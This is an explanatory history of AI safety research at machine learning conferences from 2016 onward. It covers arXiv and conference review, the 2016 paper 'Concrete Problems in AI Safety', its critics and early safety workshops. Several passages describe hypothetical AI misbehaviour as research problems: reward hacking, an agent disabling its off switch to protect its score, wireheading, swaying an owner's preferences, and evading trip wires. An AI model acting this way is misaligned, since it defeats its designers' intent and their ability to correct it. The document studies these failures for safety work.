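# AI safety papers at mainstream machine learning conferences, 2016 to 2026

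## Publishing in machine learning, and AI safety writing before 2016

AI safety is research meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. People disagree about where the field ends, so estimates of its size depend on the definition used. A large part of it is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the early writing was about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics, which studies how AI harms people and groups, for example through discrimination or loss of privacy, developed as a largely separate field.

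In 2015 most AI safety writing appeared on web forums, in books and in the reports of small institutes. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, had its own publishing system, centred on three large conferences: NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. Over the next ten years safety researchers brought their work into that system, and by 2026 all three conferences regularly accepted it. The changes they had to make depended a good deal on how the system works.

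### How a paper becomes public

Machine learning researchers usually release a result first as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review (scrutiny by other researchers in the field). They usually post it on arXiv, a free online server that has long been the main channel for circulating papers in physics, mathematics and computer science ahead of review, according to CERN Courier (2026).

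arXiv has gates, though low ones. Someone posting to a subject category for the first time needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. The endorser does not have to check that the paper is right, but should turn away an author who lacks the basic facts of the subject. For years most academics could skip this step, because an email address from a recognised university or institute was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that arXiv closed that route in January 2026 to hold back a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

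Volunteer moderators then look at each paper before it goes public. They check whether it has the form of a scholarly article and would interest researchers in the category, and they can decline it or move it elsewhere. They may refuse research proposals and work without original content, among other things. They do not referee the paper or send the author comments. In computer science, arXiv now also requires survey articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) to pass peer review elsewhere first. Rules like these make posting harder for a field that began with arguments and proposals, and arXiv later rejected some texts that started as forum posts.

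Posting a paper on arXiv gives the author a dated text that other people can cite. Readers often find the paper there too. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research group FAR.AI, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference meets.

The next step up is a workshop, a one-day meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers and lighter review. The conference chooses the workshops, and each workshop's organisers then call for papers and choose which to accept. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting, after asking reviewers to weigh the organisers, the speakers and the likely impact as well as the science. A few well-regarded researchers can therefore hold a meeting on a subject that the main programme's reviewers barely know, and pick reviewers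 who know it. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning that a paper shown there does not count as formally published, and NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to the main conference later. A workshop paper brings an audience and some criticism, but much less credit than a main-conference paper.

The main conference is the peer-reviewed programme. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers describes the procedure. Authors submit up to nine pages, plus references and appendices, with their names removed. Reviewers, also anonymous, score the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. An area chair, a researcher who manages the reviewing of a batch of papers, gives the authors early notice of the objections that could decide the outcome. The authors reply in writing but cannot revise the paper. The reviewers and area chair then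 discuss it further, the area chair drafts a decision, and senior area chairs and the program chairs compare decisions across the conference.

Anonymity in peer review is imperfect because authors may keep a preprint online under their own names during review. NeurIPS can only tell reviewers not to look for the preprint and warn authors against advertising it aggressively.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept roughly one submission in four. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.5%) to the main track of its 2025 meeting. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 (about 26.6%). ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions (27.4%), but the 19,525 include 5,042 that authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers removed for breaking rules. ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that reached a decision,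 so rates from different conferences are only roughly comparable.

Most accepted papers get only a poster, a printed summary that the authors stand beside in a hall to answer questions. Of the 4,035 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2024, 326 were featured as "spotlights" and 61 as "orals" (talks to an audience), according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a third-party tally. Even fewer papers win awards. For the 2026 main-track awards, the program chairs of NeurIPS (2026) chose four best papers and two runners-up from about 85 candidates, most of which had high reviewer scores.

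### What reviewers reward

The scoring guide favours technically solid work with a thorough evaluation, which in machine learning usually means experiments. It gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject. A theoretical paper can use proofs instead. A paper that argues for a view fits these criteria badly, and NeurIPS had no separate track for such papers until 2025. That year it accepted 40 of the 496 it fully considered, about 8%, a much lower rate than in the main track (NeurIPS, 2025).

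Conference organisers acknowledge that papers on new subjects are also harder to review fairly. NeurIPS tells area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", and asks them to correct for it. In their account of 2025, the NeurIPS program chairs wrote that the existing pool of reviewers may lack the background for new topics, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle while a topic's own experts are still emerging. These remarks are not measurements and are not specifically about AI safety, but they fit the position of safety papers in 2016 rather well, since few people in the reviewer pool could have told a good one from a bad one. According to the same account, area chairs sometimes fought for papers that reviewers disagreed about, and the program chairs often sided with them, so one sympathetic area chair can make the difference for a disputed paper.

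### Why conferences count for more than journals

In most sciences, careers depend mainly on journal articles. *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of how Hungary evaluates its computer scientists, cites a German Research Foundation report that found computer science to be the only field where conference papers play a central role and journals carry less weight. Part of the appeal of conferences is speed, since they have fixed dates for submissions and decisions, while a journal review can be long and detailed.

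Machine learning has respected journals, but authors who have published in them still want a place at the conference. In 2026, NeurIPS gave poster space to 88 papers from three journals, offering it as a way to gain visibility (NeurIPS, 2026).

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) write in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that people who hire, promote or fund researchers treat a paper's acceptance at ICLR as a sign of its quality. They found that as the number of reviewed papers grew eightfold between the 2023 and 2027 conferences, more papers bunched near the cutoff, where ordinary disagreement between reviewers decides whether a paper is accepted. They also simulated the reviewing, using the scores that reviewers gave in each year. Of the papers that a very large panel of reviewers would place in the best 10%, the simulated conference turned down about an eighth under 2023 conditions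 and about a quarter under those of 2027. An acceptance from the mid-2020s is therefore weaker evidence of an individual paper's quality than an older one.

The growth began well before that. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted the papers at five leading AI conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, and the broader meetings AAAI and IJCAI. The total rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. IJCAI did not meet in 2014, so the first number covers four conferences and the tenfold rise slightly overstates the growth. Attendance at ICML also rose, from 2,429 people in 2017 to more than 20,000 in person in 2026, when general registration sold out for the first time.

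This growth makes the number of papers on a topic a misleading measure of its prominence. A topic that kept the same share of accepted papers would have had ten times as many in 2024 as in 2014. The safety share, which is the percentage of a conference's accepted papers that are about safety, is more useful.

### AI safety writing in 2015

Worry about machines that pursue the wrong goal is older than machine learning conferences. The online *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell later credited with a clear statement of the problem. As an organised activity, though, AI safety dates from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that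 the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, seeded LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment work would first appear. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, followed in 2018. (These two sites are "the forums" in what follows.)

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the subject to a wider public. It argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be very hard to control, and that this problem needed to be solved before anyone built one. In 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on AI drew more attention to the subject. Little of this discussion reached mainstream machine learning conferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published technical reports, and a few papers appeared at small meetings.

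Most academics, meanwhile, stayed away from AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Both work in academic machine learning, but two people's recollections can't replace a survey, and Transformer's main funder also pays for much AI safety work.

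Three ideas from this literature come back, under various names, in the conference papers of the following decade.

The first is the misspecified goal. Designers give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the machine pursues exactly what they wrote. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI supplied the standard illustration, an AI whose task is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It does this without malice, because its objective includes nothing except paperclips. A more ordinary version arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent (a program that acts) by rewarding it for what it does. For example, a maintenance program that earns reward whenever the number of reported faults falls could either repair the faults or switch off the reporting. Researchers call switching off the reporting reward hacking,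 which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

An agent may also resist shutdown. Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal, and Bostrom later defended a version of the claim. For example, suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if someone switches it off first, and the chance of that is one in five. Its expected score is 8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables it, so disabling the switch scores better even though survival isn't part of the agent's goal.

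Giving the agent 10 points for shutting down as well removes its reason to block the switch, but gives it no reason to keep the switch working. If the designers offer 11 points by mistake, the agent does best by provoking someone into pressing the switch. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied formal versions of this problem in "Corrigibility", presented at an AAAI workshop in January 2015. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They wanted an agent that would shut down when told to, would not try to prevent or bring about the order, and would build the same behaviour into any agents it made. None of the schemes they examined met all these conditions, and they left the problem open.

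Wireheading takes its name from experiments in which animals with electrodes in their brains repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as a signal, such as a number from a sensor or from a person at a keyboard. If the agent can tamper with the source of that signal, it can raise the number directly instead of doing the task. A perfectly written objective would not prevent this, because the fault lies in the equipment that delivers the reward. Such an agent would also have a reason to keep people away from the equipment, since they might repair it.

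In 2015 the case for all three rested on thought experiments and on mathematics about idealised agents. No one had a trained system that refused to shut down, and reviewers had hardly any experiments to check. Whatever its merits, this work was a poor fit for a scoring guide like the one NeurIPS uses today.

Machine learning researchers were working on related problems of their own. They knew that a model can fail under distributional shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. They had begun to study adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model err. Some worked on interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. These topics already had datasets, experiments and a place at the main conferences, and papers on them seldom mentioned extinction. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described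 several of the older safety concerns in terms much closer to those machine learning researchers used.

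## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five research problems that they thought machine learning researchers could start testing straight away. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. John Schulman was at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley.

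The authors worked in machine learning, unlike most earlier writers on AI safety, but several also knew those writers well. The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 open letter, had given Christiano a grant. In the acknowledgements, the authors thanked Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI. Holden Karnofsky (2016) described four of the six as friends and technical advisors of the Open Philanthropy Project, the funder he led, in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

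Amodei explained his motives a year later in a podcast, Robert Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI* (2017). He had read the older safety writing and found nothing in it to work on. His colleagues in machine learning mostly thought AI safety was about machines maliciously turning on their creators, or worried that talking about it would feed that fear. He thought this was "a silly state of affairs", since anyone could research ways to make systems more reliable without touching on such fears.

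### What counts as an accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents. An accident occurs when a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". The cause has to lie in the machine learning, for example in a badly chosen objective or a careless training process, so a criminal who uses a working system to hurt people has not caused an accident. Amodei and colleagues remark that in public discussion people often use "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. Many people use the term more broadly, to include deliberate misuse.

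"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by cause. Sometimes the designer has chosen the wrong objective function, the quantity that training pushes the system to maximise, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. In other cases the designer can tell good results from bad ones, but checking often is impractical, and the system guesses wrongly between checks. Finally, the system may behave badly despite having the right objective, because it had too little data, poorly chosen data or a model too simple for the job.

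### The five problems

The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices. Two of them come from a wrong objective. One is negative side effects, meaning damage that the objective doesn't penalize. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and a vase is in the way, it will probably knock the vase over.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers intended. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can turn off its cameras, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. The same problem can arise when designers reward something that usually accompanies good work. A robot may use more bleach when it cleans more, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law: when a measure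 becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

There were a few real cases by then. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. Reinforcement learning agents had won video games by exploiting glitches. Amodei soon had a clearer example from OpenAI, which he described to Wiblin. In a boat-racing game where the player scores by hitting targets along the course, the agent found a small lagoon full of targets where it could circle without ever finishing the race.

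Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an agent whose objective takes a lot of time or effort to check. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but that would take too much of their time. Amodei and colleagues suggest training agents that see their true reward only occasionally and learn to predict it from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. As a first experiment, they propose revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as usual.

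The last two problems arise in learning. An agent that learns by trial and error may do something it can't undo, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. This is the problem of safe exploration, which researchers had already studied more than the other four. Engineers usually handle it with fixed rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers can list the dangers in advance, which is harder for an agent that runs, say, a power grid. Alternatives include training the agent in simulation and letting it explore only where a trusted controller could still rescue it.

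The fifth problem is distributional shift, in which a system faces a setting different from the one it was trained in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use chemicals far too harsh for an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. Amodei and colleagues argue that a system in a new setting should usually perform well and should detect when it is performing badly.

One standard method shows why this is hard. It assumes that the link between an input x and the right answer y stays the same, so p(y|x) = q(y|x), where p is the probability in the training data and q is the probability in the new setting. It gives each training example the weight q(x)/p(x), so an example that is three times as common in the new setting counts three times as much. If the settings differ a lot, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimates become useless. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"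 also says that the assumption is untestable, so the system could fail without anyone noticing.

In a notorious case of this problem, Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. Amodei, who had worked at Google, cited it that August in Ariel Conn's podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016). He attributed the error partly to training photos that showed mostly white people. He said the software should have detected that the pictures were unlike its training data and labelled them more cautiously.

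### Why it is hard to penalise side effects

The designer of the box-moving robot could penalize it for breaking the vase. But nobody can list everything in an office worth protecting, so Amodei and colleagues look for one general penalty on changing the environment.

The simplest version penalises the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box straight through the vase and 9 for taking the slower route around it. Let d be the number of objects that have changed, with a penalty of 2 points for each. Going through the vase changes both the box and the vase, so it scores 10 − 4 = 6. Going around changes only the box and scores 9 − 2 = 7, so the robot goes around, as the designer hoped.

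Now suppose five people are about to arrive and put their coffee cups on the desks. The cups also count as changes from the room's starting state, no matter who brought them. With six changed objects (the box and five cups), the careful route scores 9 − 12 = −3. If the robot first locks the door, only the box and the door have changed, and it scores 9 − 4 = 5. The penalty was meant to prevent harm, but it gives the robot a reason to lock people out of their office. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that a robot with this kind of penalty would resist all changes, including those caused by natural processes or other people.

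It is better to compare the room with how it would have ended up if the robot had stood still. People would have brought their coffee anyway, so the cups they bring add no penalty. If the robot leaves the door open, only the box is different, and it scores 9 − 2 = 7. If it locks the door, seven things are different (the box, the door and five missing cups), and it scores 9 − 14 = −5.

| What the robot does | Penalty for distance from the start | Penalty for distance from the passive outcome |
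|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | −3 | 7 |
| Locks the door | 5 | −5 |

Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. Suppose the robot is already holding a heavy box above someone's foot, and "standing still" means switching off its motors. The box would fall and break the foot, and because the robot is compared against that outcome, it loses points for preventing the injury. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests starting from a policy known to be safe, if not very good, and improving on it, but this helps only where someone has such a policy.

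The choice of d also causes problems. A spinning fan is constantly changing if d tracks the exact position of its blades, but unchanging if d only registers that the fan is on. Someone has to decide which differences matter, which is similar to the original task of listing everything the robot should leave alone.

Another idea is to penalise the robot for being able to affect its surroundings, even if it never does. A cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, roughly how much information an agent's possible actions carry about its future state. But empowerment doesn't measure how large an agent's effects are. A button that cuts off the power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not, while an agent has maximum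 empowerment if someone nearby is writing down everything it does. Penalising empowerment could even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls these ideas preliminary and suggests starting small, with a simulated room full of vases that are arranged differently each time. Other researchers built similar tests. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to preventing accidents, describes one from a set called AI Safety Gridworlds, in which an agent has to reach a location without irreversibly changing its surroundings.

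### Old ideas under new names

Much of this came from the older safety literature. For example, Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking "a generalization of the wireheading problem". They list six ways reward hacking can arise, and wireheading is the last, under the heading "environmental embedding".

The broader category, reward hacking, also included ordinary engineering faults. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an advertising program that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. An engineer who would dismiss a story about electrodes in the brain could recognise that as a bug. The old name, wireheading, didn't disappear at once. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), who was at the Future of Life Institute and had given feedback on the paper, wrote of "reward hacking (also known as wireheading)" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*.

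Side effects had already been discussed as the problem of "low impact agents". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits this to Stuart Armstrong's 2012 LessWrong post "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed", which its bibliography lists only by author, title and year. Armstrong wanted to know how to limit a very powerful AI's effect on the world. The mathematical question in the 2016 paper is much the same, but the example is a robot and a vase instead of a powerful AI.

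"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has only one sentence on shutdown, one of the main subjects of the older literature. It appears in a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a person work together towards the person's goals. The authors say that researchers can use this method to make sure an agent doesn't stop a person from switching it off, and add in brackets that shutdown is "an interesting problem in its own right". They cite new work on interruptible agents, but not "Corrigibility" or Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", and they don't explain why an agent might block its off switch.

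Scalable oversight had a shorter history. The authors say in a footnote that their discussion of occasional rewards draws heavily on an informal essay by one of them, Christiano, from his blog AI Control.

### The case for leaving out extreme scenarios

Amodei and colleagues explain the change of tone in their introduction. Public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, for which they cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They think that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". For the latter claim they cite the critics Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence.

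The complaint about precision is only partly fair. "Corrigibility" stated exact requirements for an agent and proved where particular schemes fell short, but it lacked a way to find out whether the mathematics described any real system. Amodei came closer to the real objection when he told Wiblin that long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality, and that abstract talk about utility functions hid assumptions nobody was discussing.

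He also argued that the same things can go wrong in weak systems and powerful ones. If so, researchers can study a failure in a video game now and update their methods as systems improve. He called it an "explicit strategy" to find problems with both a short-term and a long-term version, so that the two kinds of work no longer competed.

I find this convincing for some failures and not for others.

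The boat in the lagoon and a far more capable agent with a badly written goal have the same basic fault. Other failures depend on how capable the agent is. For example, Amodei and colleagues suggest "trip wires", weaknesses deliberately left in a system so that designers can catch an agent exploiting them. They concede that a sufficiently capable agent could recognise the trip wire, avoid it and do something harmful that is less obvious. Designers would learn little about that case from a trip wire that catches every weak agent in the laboratory. In 2017, Amodei said that some problems are almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but he doubted that anyone could identify them yet.

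Another argument was that the research would be useful even if the long-term worries proved unfounded. Jeff Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, reports that Amodei wanted safety work to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning. Kaufman asked why industry wouldn't then do it anyway. Amodei replied that safety and transparency are difficult and bring more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so companies will tend to underinvest in them.

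Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why a very powerful AI couldn't destroy humanity, although he disagreed with people at MIRI who considered that the likely result. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is much more reserved, and says in its conclusion that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge" than that of small ones and that it is prudent to prepare.

### What the paper left out

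"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses Bostrom and MIRI in its related-work section, under the heading "Futurist Community". It credits MIRI with studying several of the same issues, including wireheading, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and correctly notes that these groups had not focused much on modern machine learning. This distinction showed machine learning readers that they could work on the five problems without joining the futurists.

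The same section lists fairness, privacy, misuse and several other topics separately as related problems. The authors say they strongly support work on these. Still, listing them separately defined AI safety as a technical subject adjacent to AI ethics.

The paper omits some of the older literature's central worries. It does not describe an AI taking power from people or an agent deceiving its makers about its goals. Its closest passages briefly discuss an agent that sees through a trip wire, a robot that hides messes, and an agent that may have an incentive "to coerce or harm" the person who provides its reward.

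An agent with goals of its own also doesn't fit naturally into any of the three categories. In the third, the designer has specified the right objective, and the authors assume that the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect. But training might produce an agent that understands the world very well and pursues something other than the objective it was trained on. The authors come close to this idea in a footnote, where they note that when one agent delegates work to others, the subordinate agents may not serve its real goals. They call the parallel with human designers "intriguing" but don't pursue it.

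### Reception

OpenAI and Google both promoted the paper. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote on Google's research blog that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. Most press coverage described the paper in similar terms. MIT Technology Review wrote that Google was trying to find "a middle way", while eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) connected the paper with recent work by Google's DeepMind on a "kill switch" for AI.

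The older safety community was pleased too. MIRI's newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda", and Karnofsky said it showed the sort of research he would be most excited to fund. In the LessWrong thread on the paper, one commenter liked that its robot failures were unlike those in the Terminator films, because people might then discuss them more seriously.

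Much of this praise came from the authors' employers, friends and allies. Oren Etzioni's approval is better evidence. He ran the Allen Institute for AI and had criticised warnings about AI as too vague for scientists to engage with. He told MIT Technology Review that these were "the right people asking the right questions", but left open whether the experiments would be useful in practice. Amodei said on Conn's podcast that the overall reaction had been more positive than he expected, and that AI researchers were among those who liked the paper. A year later, he told Wiblin that some colleagues at OpenAI now saw how to do safety research, while others saw ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to very powerful AI.

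MIRI was moving in a similar direction. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) surveyed eight research areas in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and two of their main concerns were choosing the right objective and avoiding unintended consequences. In August, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would work on this agenda. The change should not be credited to *Concrete Problems*, which had been out for only a few weeks. Taylor had discussed that paper with its authors before publication.

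The paper seems never to have appeared at a conference. Google's page for it lists only the arXiv preprint, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of safety research, still cites the preprint. It would have been an awkward conference submission because it was 29 pages long, cited 170 works and reported no new experiments. Under arXiv's current rules for surveys and position papers, it might have needed to pass peer review before being posted there.

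*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became influential without conference publication or peer review. Two years after it appeared, Shagun Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called it "still one of the most important pieces on AI safety". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls it a "landmark paper" and organises its own discussion of safety around the five problems. The authors' reputations, Google's name and the ease of taking up the problems probably helped a good deal. Interest in such problems was already growing. Two months before the paper appeared, organisers had called for papers for an ICML workshop on reliable machine learning.

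### Criticism from real accidents

The most direct challenge to the list was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which took three of the five problems and looked for an actual failure of each kind. Raji and Dobbe were then at the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre that studies the social effects of AI. Their short workshop paper reached arXiv in 2024, although its newest sources date from 2020.

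Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crossing. The operator had been looking at a phone. According to Raji and Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture" and found that Uber's managers could monitor their operators but rarely did. In the other crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment but had come to rely too much on the system. Both cars had a working safety mechanism that the people responsible for using it did not use.

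Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Netflix released subscribers' records to the contestants, and some subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may know about such harm and go ahead because it benefits, so the harm is not a well-meaning designer's oversight. They add that building a system can hurt people, such as the badly paid workers who label its training data, before the system takes any action.

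To illustrate scalable oversight, they describe Watson, a cancer adviser that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas commissioned from IBM for $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. They also say that Watson could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on evidence from very few patients, and that the programme shut down as a result. However, they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the shutdown, so the drug could not have caused it. The example still shows the danger of training on a substitute for what doctors need.

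They conclude from these cases that safety research should pay more attention to everyday engineering, start from real failures, and consider everyone a system affects as well as whether it did what its designer intended.

The best reply is in the 2016 paper itself. Amodei and colleagues limited their subject to accidents in machine learning and did not offer a complete theory of how AI causes harm. They listed privacy as a separate problem, so the Netflix case falls outside their subject. They also warned that methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing. They did consider other people's interests, describing side effects as a stand-in for harm to others and saying that the real aim is to understand everyone affected and avoid hurting them.

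The car crashes also fit the list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" better than Raji and Dobbe allow. A pedestrian away from a crossing and a white truck against a bright sky look like cases of distributional shift, one of the two problems they skipped. A car that recognised the pedestrian or the truck would not have needed an alert driver.

The criticism does hold for human supervision, however. Several of the 2016 proposals rely on a person to answer the agent's questions or approve its riskier actions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns that this supervision would be expensive and scarce, and explores ways to use less of it. It says very little about whether the person would be paying attention when needed. Uber paid someone to watch the road, and according to Raji and Dobbe, the managers who could have checked on that person rarely did.

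## Conference workshops on reliability, alignment and safety, 2016 to 2019

The first meetings that safety researchers organised at the big conferences were workshops. The earliest, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", was a one-day workshop at ICML in New York in June 2016. Jacob Steinhardt posted its call for papers on 5 April, before the release of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he wrote with five others. Workshops with the same title followed at NIPS 2016 and ICML 2017, then "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" at NIPS 2017 and "Safe Machine Learning" at ICLR 2019. Steinhardt or Adrian Weller of Cambridge helped organise each of the five.

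### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

The other organisers in New York were Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. Steinhardt (2016) opened the call by asking how we can be confident that a system that has worked well so far will cope with new or hostile inputs. He gave autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as examples, and invited work on robustness, adaptation and monitoring. He did not mention superintelligence, alignment or existential risk.

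A few of Steinhardt's phrases point to the older literature. He wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", which is close to the title of the 2015 open letter. He asked how an agent should act in a radically new setting when it is unsure of its own loss function (the quantity that training is meant to minimize), and how to give people tools to "meaningfully intervene" when problems arise. The second question could refer to the shutdown problem discussed by MIRI researchers or to ordinary engineering safeguards, such as a car's emergency brakes.

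The second workshop took place in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. Dietterich and the two MIRI researchers had left the organising team, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto had joined it. The sponsors were the Open Philanthropy Project and two Cambridge institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The words "existential risk" appear in the call only as part of CSER's name.

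When Steinhardt (2016) sent out this call in September, he added awareness and value learning as themes. Awareness was a system's ability to recognise its own limits, and value learning was about how a system could learn what people care about and act when unsure of it. The conference's own description, NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, has only four themes, omitting value learning. The organisers may have been short of space. In both versions they said they wanted to strengthen "the field of reliability engineering for machine learning systems".

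The programme in the NIPS 2016 workshop book includes talks on a scoring system for testing machine learning products, a debugger for Google's TensorFlow software, and avoiding collisions between aircraft. Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, spoke about them. Only one title clearly suggests alignment, "Learning Reliable Objectives", by the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan.

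Some papers were closer to the older concerns. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the workshop "also covered long-term problems" and picked out three papers. In one of them, Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that earns reward while it is still learning what the reward should be. Such an agent may try to influence what it learns. For example, if tea is easier to make than coffee, the agent gains by getting its owner to say "tea".

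"Should Robots Have Off Switches?", a December workshop paper by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, examined the drawbacks of rewarding a robot for obedience. Amodei and colleagues had included only one sentence about shutdown in their June paper.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues studied why agents can repeat disasters they have learned to avoid. As an agent gets better at avoiding disasters, it encounters fewer of them and can forget what they look like. The researchers' remedy, "intrinsic fear", is a separate model that estimates how likely each situation is to end in disaster within a few steps.

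CSER described the meeting as having "29 cutting-edge papers in AI safety". Its stated reason for sponsoring the meeting was that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". NIPS attendees, however, saw a workshop on reliability engineering. Both descriptions are fair if AI safety covers anything that prevents serious harm, since preventing aircraft collisions would count. But 29 is a poor measure of how much work addressed the long-term risks that CSER exists to study. Krakovna's three papers are a better guide, although she was choosing highlights and did not try to count every relevant paper.

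Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Milli ran the third workshop, in Sydney on 11 August 2017. Weller (2017) circulated a call that again began with self-driving cars and surgical assistants. "Value alignment" and "reward hacking" now had their own headings, but only in the list of sample questions, with a link to OpenAI's post on faulty reward functions. The organisers also asked what happens to a system's guarantees if the people using it are "suboptimal or even adversarial", a question that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had largely left out.

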